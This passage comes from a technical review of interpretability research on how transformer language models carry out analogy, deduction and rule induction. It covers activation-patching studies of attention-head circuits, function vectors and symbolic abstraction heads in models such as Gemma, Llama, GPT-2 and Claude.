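Once the vectors are aligned, the model can apply the functor by addition. Suppose three items have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), and their counterparts have (1, 5), (0, 6) and (2, 7). Adding (0, 5) to each item's vector gives its counterpart's vector. The model can learn this shift from the first two pairs and apply it to the third, if the third counterpart's relations have already placed it at (2, 7). In the trained network, the head at the position of f fetches the item's vector, and the residual stream adds it to the vector for f. As the model improved, the vector for f pointed more closely in the direction from items to their counterparts.

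The model therefore learns most of the analogy during training, when gradient descent aligns the two sets. The forward pass only adds a vector, and f specifies which mapping to apply. Minegishi and colleagues also report that models can learn the task without an explicit symbol for the functor, though this is harder.

Whether models learned to find counterparts depended heavily on the training conditions. With 1,000 relation labels, some models learned to do so and later lost the ability. Withholding 90 per cent of the counterparts prevented the ability from emerging. Weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, made learning faster at values of 0.01 and 0.1 but blocked it at 1. Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never succeeded, those with 128 or 256 often did, and 512 made learning harder again. Deeper models also did worse until Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning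 rate. Accuracy on new chains depended much less on these choices and improved steadily with model size.

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether pretrained models do something similar. They gave the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 a text that described two small sets with the same relations and asked for the counterpart of an item. This tests in-context learning because the model has to align the sets within a forward pass. In the later layers, the Dirichlet energy fell as the probability of the correct answer rose. The same pattern appeared in Llama models and in a test with natural-language analogies. The evidence is mostly correlational, as they acknowledge, and activation patching would be needed to show whether the alignment produces the answer.

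### Predicting a further property

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) defines analogy differently, as the inference that if two things share some properties and one has a further property, the other probably has it too. For example, chairs and sofas are both for resting, and a sofa is furniture, so a chair is probably furniture.

Their theory explains how training can produce this inference. When a simplified one-layer transformer learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting, it gives them nearly the same internal vector. When it then learns that a sofa is furniture, its output for "chair" changes too. Xu and colleagues proved that this works if the model learns all the facts together or learns the shared properties first. It fails if the model learns that a sofa is furniture before learning that sofas are for resting. By then, the two vectors have developed separately,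 and the last facts do not bring them together.

In the proof, only the last layer can still change at that point, which helps to bring about the failure. But the same thing happened when Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of a GPT-2 model on artificial facts. It made the inference in 100 per cent of cases when it learned the shared properties first and in 0.7 per cent when it learned one of them last. They then trained three pretrained models on everyday facts:

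| Model | All facts together | Further property last | Shared property last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The order matters here too, but the models had probably learned that chairs are furniture before the experiment, which may explain why they did better than GPT-2 in the last column. The similarity of the vectors also predicts success only roughly. In Llama, the vectors were slightly more similar when the model learned all the facts together than when it learned the further property last, but accuracy was 13 points lower.

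Xu and colleagues count every transfer of a property from one thing to a similar thing as a success, even if the conclusion is false. Reid's inference that other planets have inhabitants would therefore count as a success. In the artificial data, similar things share every property, so the model never has to learn which properties carry over.

The same mechanism can perform deduction. To get from "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" to "A leads to C", the model needs similar vectors for A and B. Xu and colleagues made these vectors similar by adding facts of the form "B leads to B" to the training data. GPT-2 combined the two steps in 99.7 per cent of cases with these facts and in none without them. The mechanism thus uses similarity between vectors for both valid steps and guesses, and does not distinguish between them.

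Xu and colleagues' account of analogy differs from that of Minegishi and colleagues. For Xu and colleagues, an analogy infers a new property of one thing from a property it shares with another. A lamp and the sun both give off light, and a lamp is hot, so the sun is probably hot too. Minegishi and colleagues instead use analogy to pair things that have the same role, without predicting any further property of either. The sun corresponds to the nucleus of an atom because planets orbit the sun as electrons orbit the nucleus in the simple model of the atom, even though a nucleus does not shine.

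Xu and colleagues say their definition also covers analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" if one compares pairs of things. The planet-sun pair does share a property with the electron-nucleus pair, since the first member orbits the second in both. But a reasoner who forms these pairs has already matched the sun with the nucleus, and Minegishi and colleagues' task tests that matching. In Gentner's account, analogy includes both matching things and predicting a further fact.

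## How pretrained language models carry out deduction

Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, where common knowledge is often enough to reach the conclusion of a deduction. To find out what these models do when a conclusion depends on the premises, researchers give them short problems and intervene on their activations.

### A puzzle with two rules

*A Implies B* (Hong et al., 2024) studies three open models, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, which have about 7, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each problem has five true-or-false variables, two rules, three facts and one question. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The problem states that A and D are true and B is false, then asks whether C is true.

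The model has to write a minimal proof that ends with the answer, here "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." If A and B were both false, the right answer would be "undetermined", because a rule doesn't tell you whether its conclusion is true when its premises are false. The letters are random, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A few solved examples come before each problem to show the format.

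The first word of the proof is the hardest. To write "A", the model must find the rule that leads to C, look up the facts about A and B, and pick whichever of the two is true, all in one forward pass. Whenever a model failed on an "or" rule, its first word was already wrong, so Hong and colleagues focused on that word.

With "or" rules only, Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof and answer about 83 per cent of the time and Mistral-7B about 70 per cent. Mistral got 96 per cent right when the question concerned the rule with one premise, so the "or" rule caused most of its errors. Both models did worse with "and" rules. Gemma-2-27B, which was tested on both kinds, reached 86 per cent, although an appendix to the same paper calls its accuracy nearly perfect. The smaller models' deductions were unreliable even when they had only two rules to choose from.

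### Changing only the question

If the question asks about E instead of C, the first word of the proof should be D. The rules and facts stay the same, and so do all the activations before the changed letter. Hong and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with E into the run with C, a method called activation patching.

To measure how far each patch pushed the model from A towards D, they used logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. Let Δ be the logit of D minus the logit of A. The effect of a patch is

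(Δ_patched − Δ_original) / (Δ_altered − Δ_original)

where "original" is the run with C and "altered" the run with E. If Δ is −6 in the original run and 6 in the altered one, a patch that raises it from −6 to −3 has an effect of 0.25. An effect of 1 would be a complete switch.

Only a few attention heads had a large effect, and most MLPs scored below 0.1. The main exception was the MLP in the first layer, which earlier research had interpreted as a further step in encoding each token.

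The other MLPs may still do preparatory computation that is the same for both questions, so this result doesn't show that they are unused. The "or" problems also require little computation from an MLP. The model only needs to find one fact that is true and concerns a premise of the rule, and an attention head can combine these two criteria in a single matching score.

### Four families of heads

Hong and colleagues then patched the queries, keys and values of the important heads separately and examined where each head attended. In Gemma-2-9B they found 13 heads in four families. The last column of the table describes one typical head from each family. The last three figures in that column exclude attention to the solved examples.

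| Family | Heads | Task | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | Find the rule that concludes the queried letter | Over 85% on that rule's conclusion |
| Rule-moving | 3 | Carry the result to the last position | About 50% on the queried letter |
| Fact-processing | 4 | Look up the facts about the rule's premises | About 60% on the sentence with the right fact |
| Decision | 2 | Pick the letter to write | About 80% on the right letter, when the model is correct |

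In the example, a locating head in layer 19 attends from the C in the question to the C at the end of "A or B implies C". The C in the rule comes after A and B, so its position can already hold information about them, and the head copies this information to the C in the question. A moving head then copies it to the colon after "Answer", where the model predicts the next token. From there, the fact-processing heads attend to "A is true", and a decision head attends to the letter A.

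The moving heads attend to the same place whatever the question is, but the information they pick up there changes, so patching their values had a large effect while patching their queries or keys had little. The locating heads, by contrast, attend to different places depending on the question. They perform the same kind of lookup as the deduction heads in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model, with the conclusion as the key. The sequence runs from the question to the rule and then to the facts, which is backward chaining with a single rule.

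Hong and colleagues also swapped the order of the two rules in the text, which does not change the answer. They gave the locating heads the keys from the reordered text, so that these heads would find the wrong rule. As expected, the model's preference for the right answer fell.

In another experiment, A was false and B was true. The results confirmed that some of the fact-processing heads respond to truth values, but showed that a head outside the circuit does too, so the list of 13 heads is incomplete. The additional head finds the right fact when the question concerns the rule with one premise, but is inconsistent on "or" rules.

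After writing "A is true", the model has to state the rule. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B both reuse their locating and decision heads for this step, at different positions in the text. This suggests that the heads perform operations the model can apply more than once in a proof.

### How much the circuit explains

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Hong and colleagues let only the circuit's heads run normally on the original question and froze every other head at its output for the other question. The table gives the model's preference for the right first word as a fraction of its normal preference. At −1, the model prefers the other question's answer as strongly as it normally prefers the right one.

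| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The circuit needs all four families. However, the frozen heads still supply everything that the two runs have in common, and the MLPs run freely. The experiment therefore shows that 13 heads are enough to switch Gemma-2-9B from one question's answer to the other's, but not that they could carry out the deduction alone. Hong and colleagues call verifying reasoning circuits a major open problem, partly because setting the lower layers to zero or to an average could break any circuit above them.

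Gemma-2-27B also has the four families of heads, though Hong and colleagues analysed it less fully because of limited computing power. Some of its fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads and influence the output directly. It also has heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the rule. If A is true and B is false, changing "or" to "and" changes the first word of the proof from A to B, since one false premise leaves C undetermined. Patching these heads strongly affected which of the two letters the model preferred. This is direct evidence that the model's answer depends on logical form and not only on finding a matching rule.

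### Waiting for the question

Hong and colleagues call the pretrained models' reasoning "lazy" because the core circuit becomes active mainly after the question appears. It does not derive consequences while the model reads the rules and facts. A forward-chaining procedure could have established both C and E by the end of the facts, whichever one the question was about.

When the question changes but the rules and facts stay the same, the locating heads find a different rule and the later heads find a different fact. The circuit therefore meets the test for goal-directed inference, at least on this small scale.

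The evidence for laziness is less complete than the evidence for goal-directedness. Changing the question cannot reveal computation that happened before it, because that computation is identical in both runs. The fact-processing heads still attend to "A is true" after the question, which suggests the model had not worked everything out beforehand. But the lower layers may have done some of the processing before the question. In the tree model, interventions showed that the last layers used path segments computed before the goal appeared.

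Hong and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a longer version of the puzzle, where each answer requires applying two rules in a row. A model with three layers, three attention heads per layer and no MLPs solved every test problem after training on two million examples. Unlike the pretrained models, it did not separate finding the rule from processing the facts.

In this small model, the second layer writes a vector at the queried letter that acts as a switch. Its sign indicates whether the question concerns the chain of one-premise rules or the chain with "and" or "or". For the chain of one-premise rules, the third layer puts more than 90 per cent of its attention on the queried letter, where a probe could already read the first word of the proof with over 97 per cent accuracy. When Hong and colleagues subtracted the average switch vector, the model consistently began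 the proof for the other chain.

For the chain with "and" or "or", the model prepares a partial answer before it identifies the right premises. A probe on the second layer's output always returned some true variable if the rule used "or" and some false variable if it used "and". The third layer then selected one that belonged to the right chain. Gemma and Mistral work in the opposite order, finding the rule first.

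The small model is less lazy in this sense, but its computation still depends on the question. When the question concerned the "and" or "or" chain, probes for the first word of the other chain's proof reached at most 32.7 per cent accuracy. The small model was more accurate than the pretrained models, so a model can deduce well without separate stages. The pretrained models may have separate stages because they have to handle a wide range of texts, but comparing one specialised model with three general ones cannot establish this.

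### Syllogisms and beliefs

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a different mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 345 million parameters. They gave it unfinished syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and counted the answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. Guessing between B and C would be right half the time.

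The early layers favour B because the text already contains "All A are B". Induction heads then detect that B has occurred twice. At the position of C, a head in layer 11 attends to the second B and writes a vector that lowers B's score. Later heads carry this information to the end of the text, where C scores higher than B. The layer-11 head lowers the score of whichever letter it attends to, so the mechanism does not depend on particular letters.

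Kim and colleagues located these components by replacing the second B with an unrelated letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then patching in activations from the intact syllogism. They also replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads with their averages, and separately did the same to all the other heads. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for every unconditionally valid form of syllogism on which the model reached at least 60 per cent accuracy.

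That threshold is low for a choice between two answers. Moreover, the circuit reaches C by ruling out B, which falls short of deriving C from the premises. A procedure that only avoided the repeated term would also choose C after "All A are B. All C are B", where "all A are C" does not follow. Success on valid forms therefore cannot exclude such a procedure.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, the circuit remained necessary, but additional heads that encode common knowledge also contributed to the output. Some of the syllogisms had false premises, such as "All people are blond", from which it follows that all pilots are blond. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a transferable mechanism, but not an abstract logical operation unaffected by beliefs about the content.

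They found similar suppression in other models, including some from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The heads' contributions became more complex as models grew, and they took this as a sign of more interference from world knowledge. World knowledge also influences models' answers. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did better when the logically correct answer matched intuition.

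### Premises that the model has to recall

Many everyday deductions rest on facts that the text leaves out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, follows from two facts stored in the weights, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But a model could also have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

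Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace the units of the MLPs. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features influenced which others. One path led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. This inference coexisted with a shortcut that led straight from Dallas to Austin.

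These traces describe the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that prepare the model to name a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered Sacramento. The intermediate conclusion, Texas, is therefore present in the activations, and the answer depends on it.

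Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They estimate that even in these cases the traces capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. Hong and colleagues mainly studied that part of the computation, but neither study follows an inference from beginning to end.

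Later work suggests that the Dallas result holds for similar questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 100 of them, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated method recovered the intermediate step in 97 cases. Suppressing that step made the correct answer less probable, and amplifying it made the correct answer more probable, even on questions the model had initially got wrong.

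Interventions can also stop the inference halfway. *ADAG* (2026) steered groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time. Steering a group labelled as concerning capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent. Steering the group for Dallas and Texas left Austin at 52.7 per cent, with Oklahoma and Atlanta the next most likely answers. Steering a group for western state capitals left Austin at 96.5 per cent.

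The intermediate step also appears in an earlier layer than the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) found that in the small model Gemma-3-4B-it, "Texas" becomes readable at the last position in layer 23 and "Austin" in layer 26. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento", but in another case a swap made it name a state instead of its capital.

### Swapping unspoken conclusions

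Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested intermediate conclusions in newer Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, at each layer, they computed a direction in the residual stream that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They could then swap an activation's components along two such directions without changing the rest of the activation.

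For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model answered 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts that require two steps. The swap made the expected new answer the most probable in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

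The direction for "spider" might contain a trace of the answer 8, in which case the swap would be weak evidence of an inference. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by comparing swaps of intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers. If the intermediate worked only through a trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But swaps of the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the models use the intermediate concept before they have computed the answer.

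In a further experiment on 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues represented the intermediate concept differently, by averaging activations over texts that imply it. They split this average into a part made up of a few word directions and a remainder. The first part carried most of the causal effect, although it accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the relevant word directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent.

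Opus 4.5 can represent more than one intermediate result in sequence. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", it needs 21 and 42 to reach 49. The direction for 21 became the strongest first, then the direction for 42 about 8 per cent of the model's depth later, and the direction for 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the results affect the answer at these depths.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different operations can use the same intermediate concept. They replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activations while it completed sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and the same swap produced the right answer for China each time. A concept that several operations can use is the kind of reusable part that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing in their network of labelled nodes.

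However, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words. Doubling its strength raised that to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. The models may compute with small numbers in some other way, or the word directions may poorly match how the models represent those numbers.

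## How pretrained language models infer rules and draw analogies

In the deduction experiments, the models either found the rules in the text or had learned them during training. In induction, a model has only examples and must work out what they have in common. In analogy, it must find a relation between two things and apply it to others. Researchers first attributed learning from examples in a text to induction heads, which only copy words from earlier in the text. Later experiments suggest that it relies on heads whose outputs represent a task, or a position in a pattern, instead of a particular word.

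### Copying after a match

Given the text "Mr Brask sold the boat. Mr", an induction head predicts "Brask". A head in the first layer copies "Mr" to the position of "Brask", and the induction head in the second layer finds it there.

One layer would not be enough, because the key a first-layer head computes at "Brask" depends only on that word and its position, not on the word before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this measure improved when induction heads formed during training and got worse when the researchers removed those heads. Removing most of the other heads seemed to improve it, which they attributed to the measure itself, because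 a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

Copying the word that followed an earlier match is different from inferring a rule. The text "hot cold, big small, wet" should continue with "dry", but it contains no earlier "wet" to match and no "dry" to copy. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads may also make looser, more abstract matches. But if a head matched "wet" with "hot" because both are adjectives, it would still copy "cold" instead of producing "dry".

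### Head outputs that carry a task

Two research groups found another mechanism at about the same time. Certain attention heads produce a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the antonym". One of the groups called this representation a function vector.

To find these heads, a researcher gives the model many lists of antonym pairs, each followed by a word to complete, and averages a head's output at the end of the text. The average keeps what the lists have in common and loses most of what is specific to any one word. The researcher then shuffles the answers in a new list, for example "hot small, big cold, wet", so that it no longer demonstrates the task, and replaces the head's output with the average. The head's score is

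P("dry") with the average − P("dry") without it

A high score means that the head's output can signal to the rest of the model which task to perform. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In most of the models, adding the function vector a third of the way through the layers restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers.

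To identify induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens, repeated once, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token it should copy. They then took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. The two scores were still related. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

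Yin and Steinhardt then removed up to 20 per cent of the heads by setting their outputs to an average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy somewhat. But when they spared the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost no more accuracy than when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

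The result was reversed on the older measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token with how well it predicts the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads. Much of the disagreement with the earlier work therefore comes from using the name "in-context learning" for both the ability to predict a long text better as it goes on, which depends more on copying, and the ability to learn a task from ten examples, which depends more on function vectors.

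The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on tasks with examples but selected induction heads for their attention to random sequences. They reduced this bias by using separate tasks for selection and testing, but the tasks share a format.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning to copy helps a head become a function-vector head, although this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They also considered whether function-vector heads combine copying with some other operation.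 If so, removing the ones that do little copying should have done less harm, but it still did considerable harm.

A function vector for "antonym" is weak evidence that the model has inferred a new rule. The model learned about antonyms in training, so the examples may only indicate which familiar task to perform. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that function vectors are also not fully abstract, because they change with the format of the question, for instance from open to multiple choice. They identified a small set of other attention heads that represent verbal relations such as "antonym" in the same way across formats. They called these representations concept vectors, but found none for "previous" and "next".

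### A pattern with new words

A better test of rule inference uses a pattern that has nothing to do with what the words mean. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. (They are not the group that built the network for following trees.) The pattern was either ABA or ABB, and the tokens were random. With ordinary words for readability, an ABA problem looks like this:

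lamp ^ river ^ lamp
cloud ^ fork ^ cloud
stone ^ apple ^

The answer is "stone". An induction head would get this wrong, because the last token is a caret and the words that followed the earlier carets are "river", "lamp", "fork", "cloud" and "apple". Memorised associations don't help either, because the words are random. Psychologists have used similar patterns to argue that people process symbols. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, the model Yang and colleagues studied most closely, solved 95 per cent of the problems.

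They propose that three kinds of attention heads solve the task in sequence:

| Heads | Layers | Where they act | What they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | Third word of each complete example | The same word earlier in that example | "Same as the first word", or A |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | End of the text | Third word of each complete example | A |
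| Retrieval heads | Late | End of the text | First word of the unfinished example | "stone" |

The abstraction heads are the most unusual part. Most of the lookups described so far return content. A head that finds "lamp" returns the vector for "lamp". Yang and colleagues argue that an abstraction head compares words but returns only a position. Suppose the value is (1, 0) at the first word of every example and (0, 1) at the second. At the second "lamp", the query matches the key at the first "lamp". If the head puts 95 per cent of its attention there and the rest on "river", its output is

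0.95 × (1, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 1) = (0.95, 0.05)

The result is the same at the second "cloud". In an ABB example, the third word matches the second, so the output is (0.05, 0.95). The words determine where the head attends, but the output depends on a word's role in the pattern and not on the word itself, so it works like a variable.

A weighted sum is also enough for the next step. A symbolic induction head averages the outputs from the two complete examples and again gets (0.95, 0.05), which means that the third word should repeat the first. If the two examples followed different patterns, the average would mix both.

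The retrieval heads then use the variable as a pointer to fetch the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example. This works only if the position of "stone" carries some mark of its role. Yang and colleagues assume that it does, based on earlier evidence that models add such marks to the vectors of words they need to track.

### Changing the pattern but not the words

Yang and colleagues tested this account with activation patching. They paired each problem with another that uses the same words but follows the other pattern:

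| | ABA problem | ABB problem |
|---|---|---|
| First example | lamp, river, lamp | river, lamp, lamp |
| Second example | cloud, fork, cloud | fork, cloud, cloud |
| Unfinished example | stone, apple | apple, stone |
| Answer | stone | stone |

The third words, "lamp" and "cloud", and the answer are the same in both problems, and only the roles differ. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of heads at "lamp" and "cloud" from the ABB problem into the ABA problem. If these outputs carry the roles, the model should apply ABB to "stone, apple" and answer "apple". Neither original problem has that answer, so the patch can't work by carrying over a finished answer.

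They scored each patch by how far it moved the model's preference:

score = (logit of "apple" − logit of "stone") after the patch − the same difference before it

In Llama-3.1 70B, patching had the expected effect in early layers at the third words, where the abstraction heads should act, and in middle layers at the end of the text, where the symbolic induction heads should act. To locate the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the ABA pattern and swapped the last two words, so that the answer changed from "stone" to "apple". Patching then had an effect in later layers at the end of the text. This result is less specific, because any head that carries the finished answer would have the same effect.

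In each case, only a small number of the model's 5,120 heads had a statistically significant effect, and their attention largely followed the predictions. For instance, the abstraction heads attended from the third word to the first in ABA problems and to the second in ABB problems, more clearly in the second example than in the first. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

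The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the scores for the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.11. The scores for symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads had a correlation of 0.86, which suggests that these are largely the same heads. At the third word of each example, the function-vector scores correlated instead with the abstraction-head scores, at 0.47. Yang and colleagues conclude that the abstraction heads compute a function vector for each example and that the symbolic induction heads combine these vectors. They measured function-vector scores only on the ABA and ABB problems, so the match may not hold for tasks such as naming a country's capital.

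### How abstract the variables are

If a head's output represents only a variable, it should be the same whichever word fills the role. Yang and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were for different pairs of problems, and compared the results with two predictions. In one, outputs are similar when the variable is the same, and in the other, when the word is the same. The table gives the correlation of the measured similarities with each prediction:

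| Heads | Same variable | Same word |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

As predicted, the abstraction and symbolic induction heads mainly represent variables, and the retrieval heads mainly represent words. But the abstraction heads' outputs still contain information about the word, and Yang and colleagues found traces of it in the symbolic induction heads too.

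These traces may not matter if another part of the vector is free of them. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a probe to tell ABA from ABB on problems using one set of words, then tested it on problems using entirely different words. The probe was more than 98 per cent accurate for both kinds of head, so the pattern is present in a form that does not depend on the words. But the probe only had to distinguish two patterns, so this result doesn't show that the heads have a general system of variables.

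The test of the abstraction heads' values has a similar limit. The values matched the prediction for variables (0.67) better than the one for words (0.17). But Yang and colleagues measured them at the first and second word of each example, and in both patterns the first word is always A and the second is always B, so the test can't distinguish "variable A" from "first position". The result is consistent with the values carrying positions, but a position becomes a variable only when a later word is matched with it.

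The symbolic induction heads could find the right place in the earlier examples by matching the variable just before the gap, as an ordinary induction head matches a word, or by matching the position within the example. ABA and ABB don't distinguish these possibilities, so Yang and colleagues also used the four-word patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The heads' queries and keys fitted the position (0.63 and 0.73) better than the previous variable (0.33 and 0.29), so the heads seem to look up what filled the same slot in the earlier examples. This suits patterns of fixed length, but if the examples vary in length, the same slot might have a different role in each.

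Yang and colleagues leave open whether the models process symbols exactly or only approximately. They point out that people are not perfectly abstract reasoners, since content affects human reasoning too. They take their results as evidence against the view that a network needs built-in symbols, but as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that abstract thought needs symbols of some kind. Goodale and Mascarenhas argued that nothing in a network's architecture explains systematic behaviour. Yang and colleagues mention two features of the transformer that may help to explain it. Queries and keys compare words in the text directly, and the values a head returns are separate from the keys it matches.

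### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments in 12 more models, bringing the total to 13 from four families: GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. With ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family solved the problems almost perfectly and had all three kinds of heads in the expected order.

The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly and had very few significant abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. The link between the mechanism and the ability therefore holds across model families, although GPT-2 also differs from the others in age and training data. However, the GPT-2 models did have heads that passed the test for symbolic induction heads, which fits the account less well. Those heads are supposed to work on the output of the abstraction heads, so passing the test may not require a variable of the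 kind Yang and colleagues describe.

They also examined two kinds of analogy. In letter-string analogies, "i j k" might become "i j l", with the last letter replaced by its successor, or "j k l" might become "i k l", with the first letter replaced by its predecessor. Llama-3.1 70B solved 99.2 per cent of the problems for one relation and 82.0 per cent for the other, given two examples. In verbal analogies, the relation was either antonym or synonym:

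- rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic : ?
- impoverished : poor, courageous : brave, lazy : ?

The answer to both is "idle", so only the relation differs, as in the paired ABA and ABB problems.

The same three stages appeared in the same order in both tasks, but often in different heads. Heads that scored highly on ABA and ABB also tended to score highly on letter strings. Heads' scores on verbal analogies had low or negative correlations with their scores on the other tasks, and antonyms and synonyms did not consistently rely on the same heads either. The evidence therefore doesn't show that one mechanism handles every relation.

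The last step also has to work differently in verbal analogies. "Idle" does not occur in the text, so no attention head can copy it from an earlier position, and the model has to use knowledge in its weights to get from "energetic" to "idle". Yang and colleagues' description of a variable that points to a stored word fits the ABA pattern much better than it fits antonyms.

### What the examples contribute

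A model can have the attention heads for a pattern before it sees any examples. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel tracked the three stages of a symbolic circuit in three model families as the number of examples grew. The circuit was detectable and affected the output well before accuracy was high. The causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold from one example to ten.

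Patching in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent when the patched prompt had no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent when it had one. A prompt with no examples doesn't indicate the pattern, so the patch must have supplied it. In another version of the abstract, titled *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel adds that patches from the symbolic induction stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common. This is stronger evidence for abstract variables than the original patching experiments, where both problems used the same words.

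Adding a scaled function vector had a similar effect, raising accuracy to as much as 86 per cent with no examples in the text. The vector largely substituted for the symbolic induction heads, but it failed if the retrieval stage was damaged. Wessel concludes that the weights already contain the mechanism for following abstract rules, and that examples supply its input. On this view, induction from examples in the text is a choice among patterns the model can already represent. The weights limit those patterns, just as they limited the hand-set network to fitting straight lines.

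### Finding a relation and then applying it

Work on function vectors mostly covers simple tasks and tests whether a vector for the task exists. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how models use a relation and where this fails. One of its prompts is "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", which the model should complete with "George Orwell". The model has to work out the relation, "author of", from one pair rather than a list of examples.

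They tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. To rule out errors caused by missing knowledge, they kept only analogies for which the model could name both authors when asked directly. They also discarded any it could solve without the first pair, because "1984 is to" may be enough to suggest Orwell. Qwen could give both facts for 2,600 analogies but still got 1,122 of them wrong.

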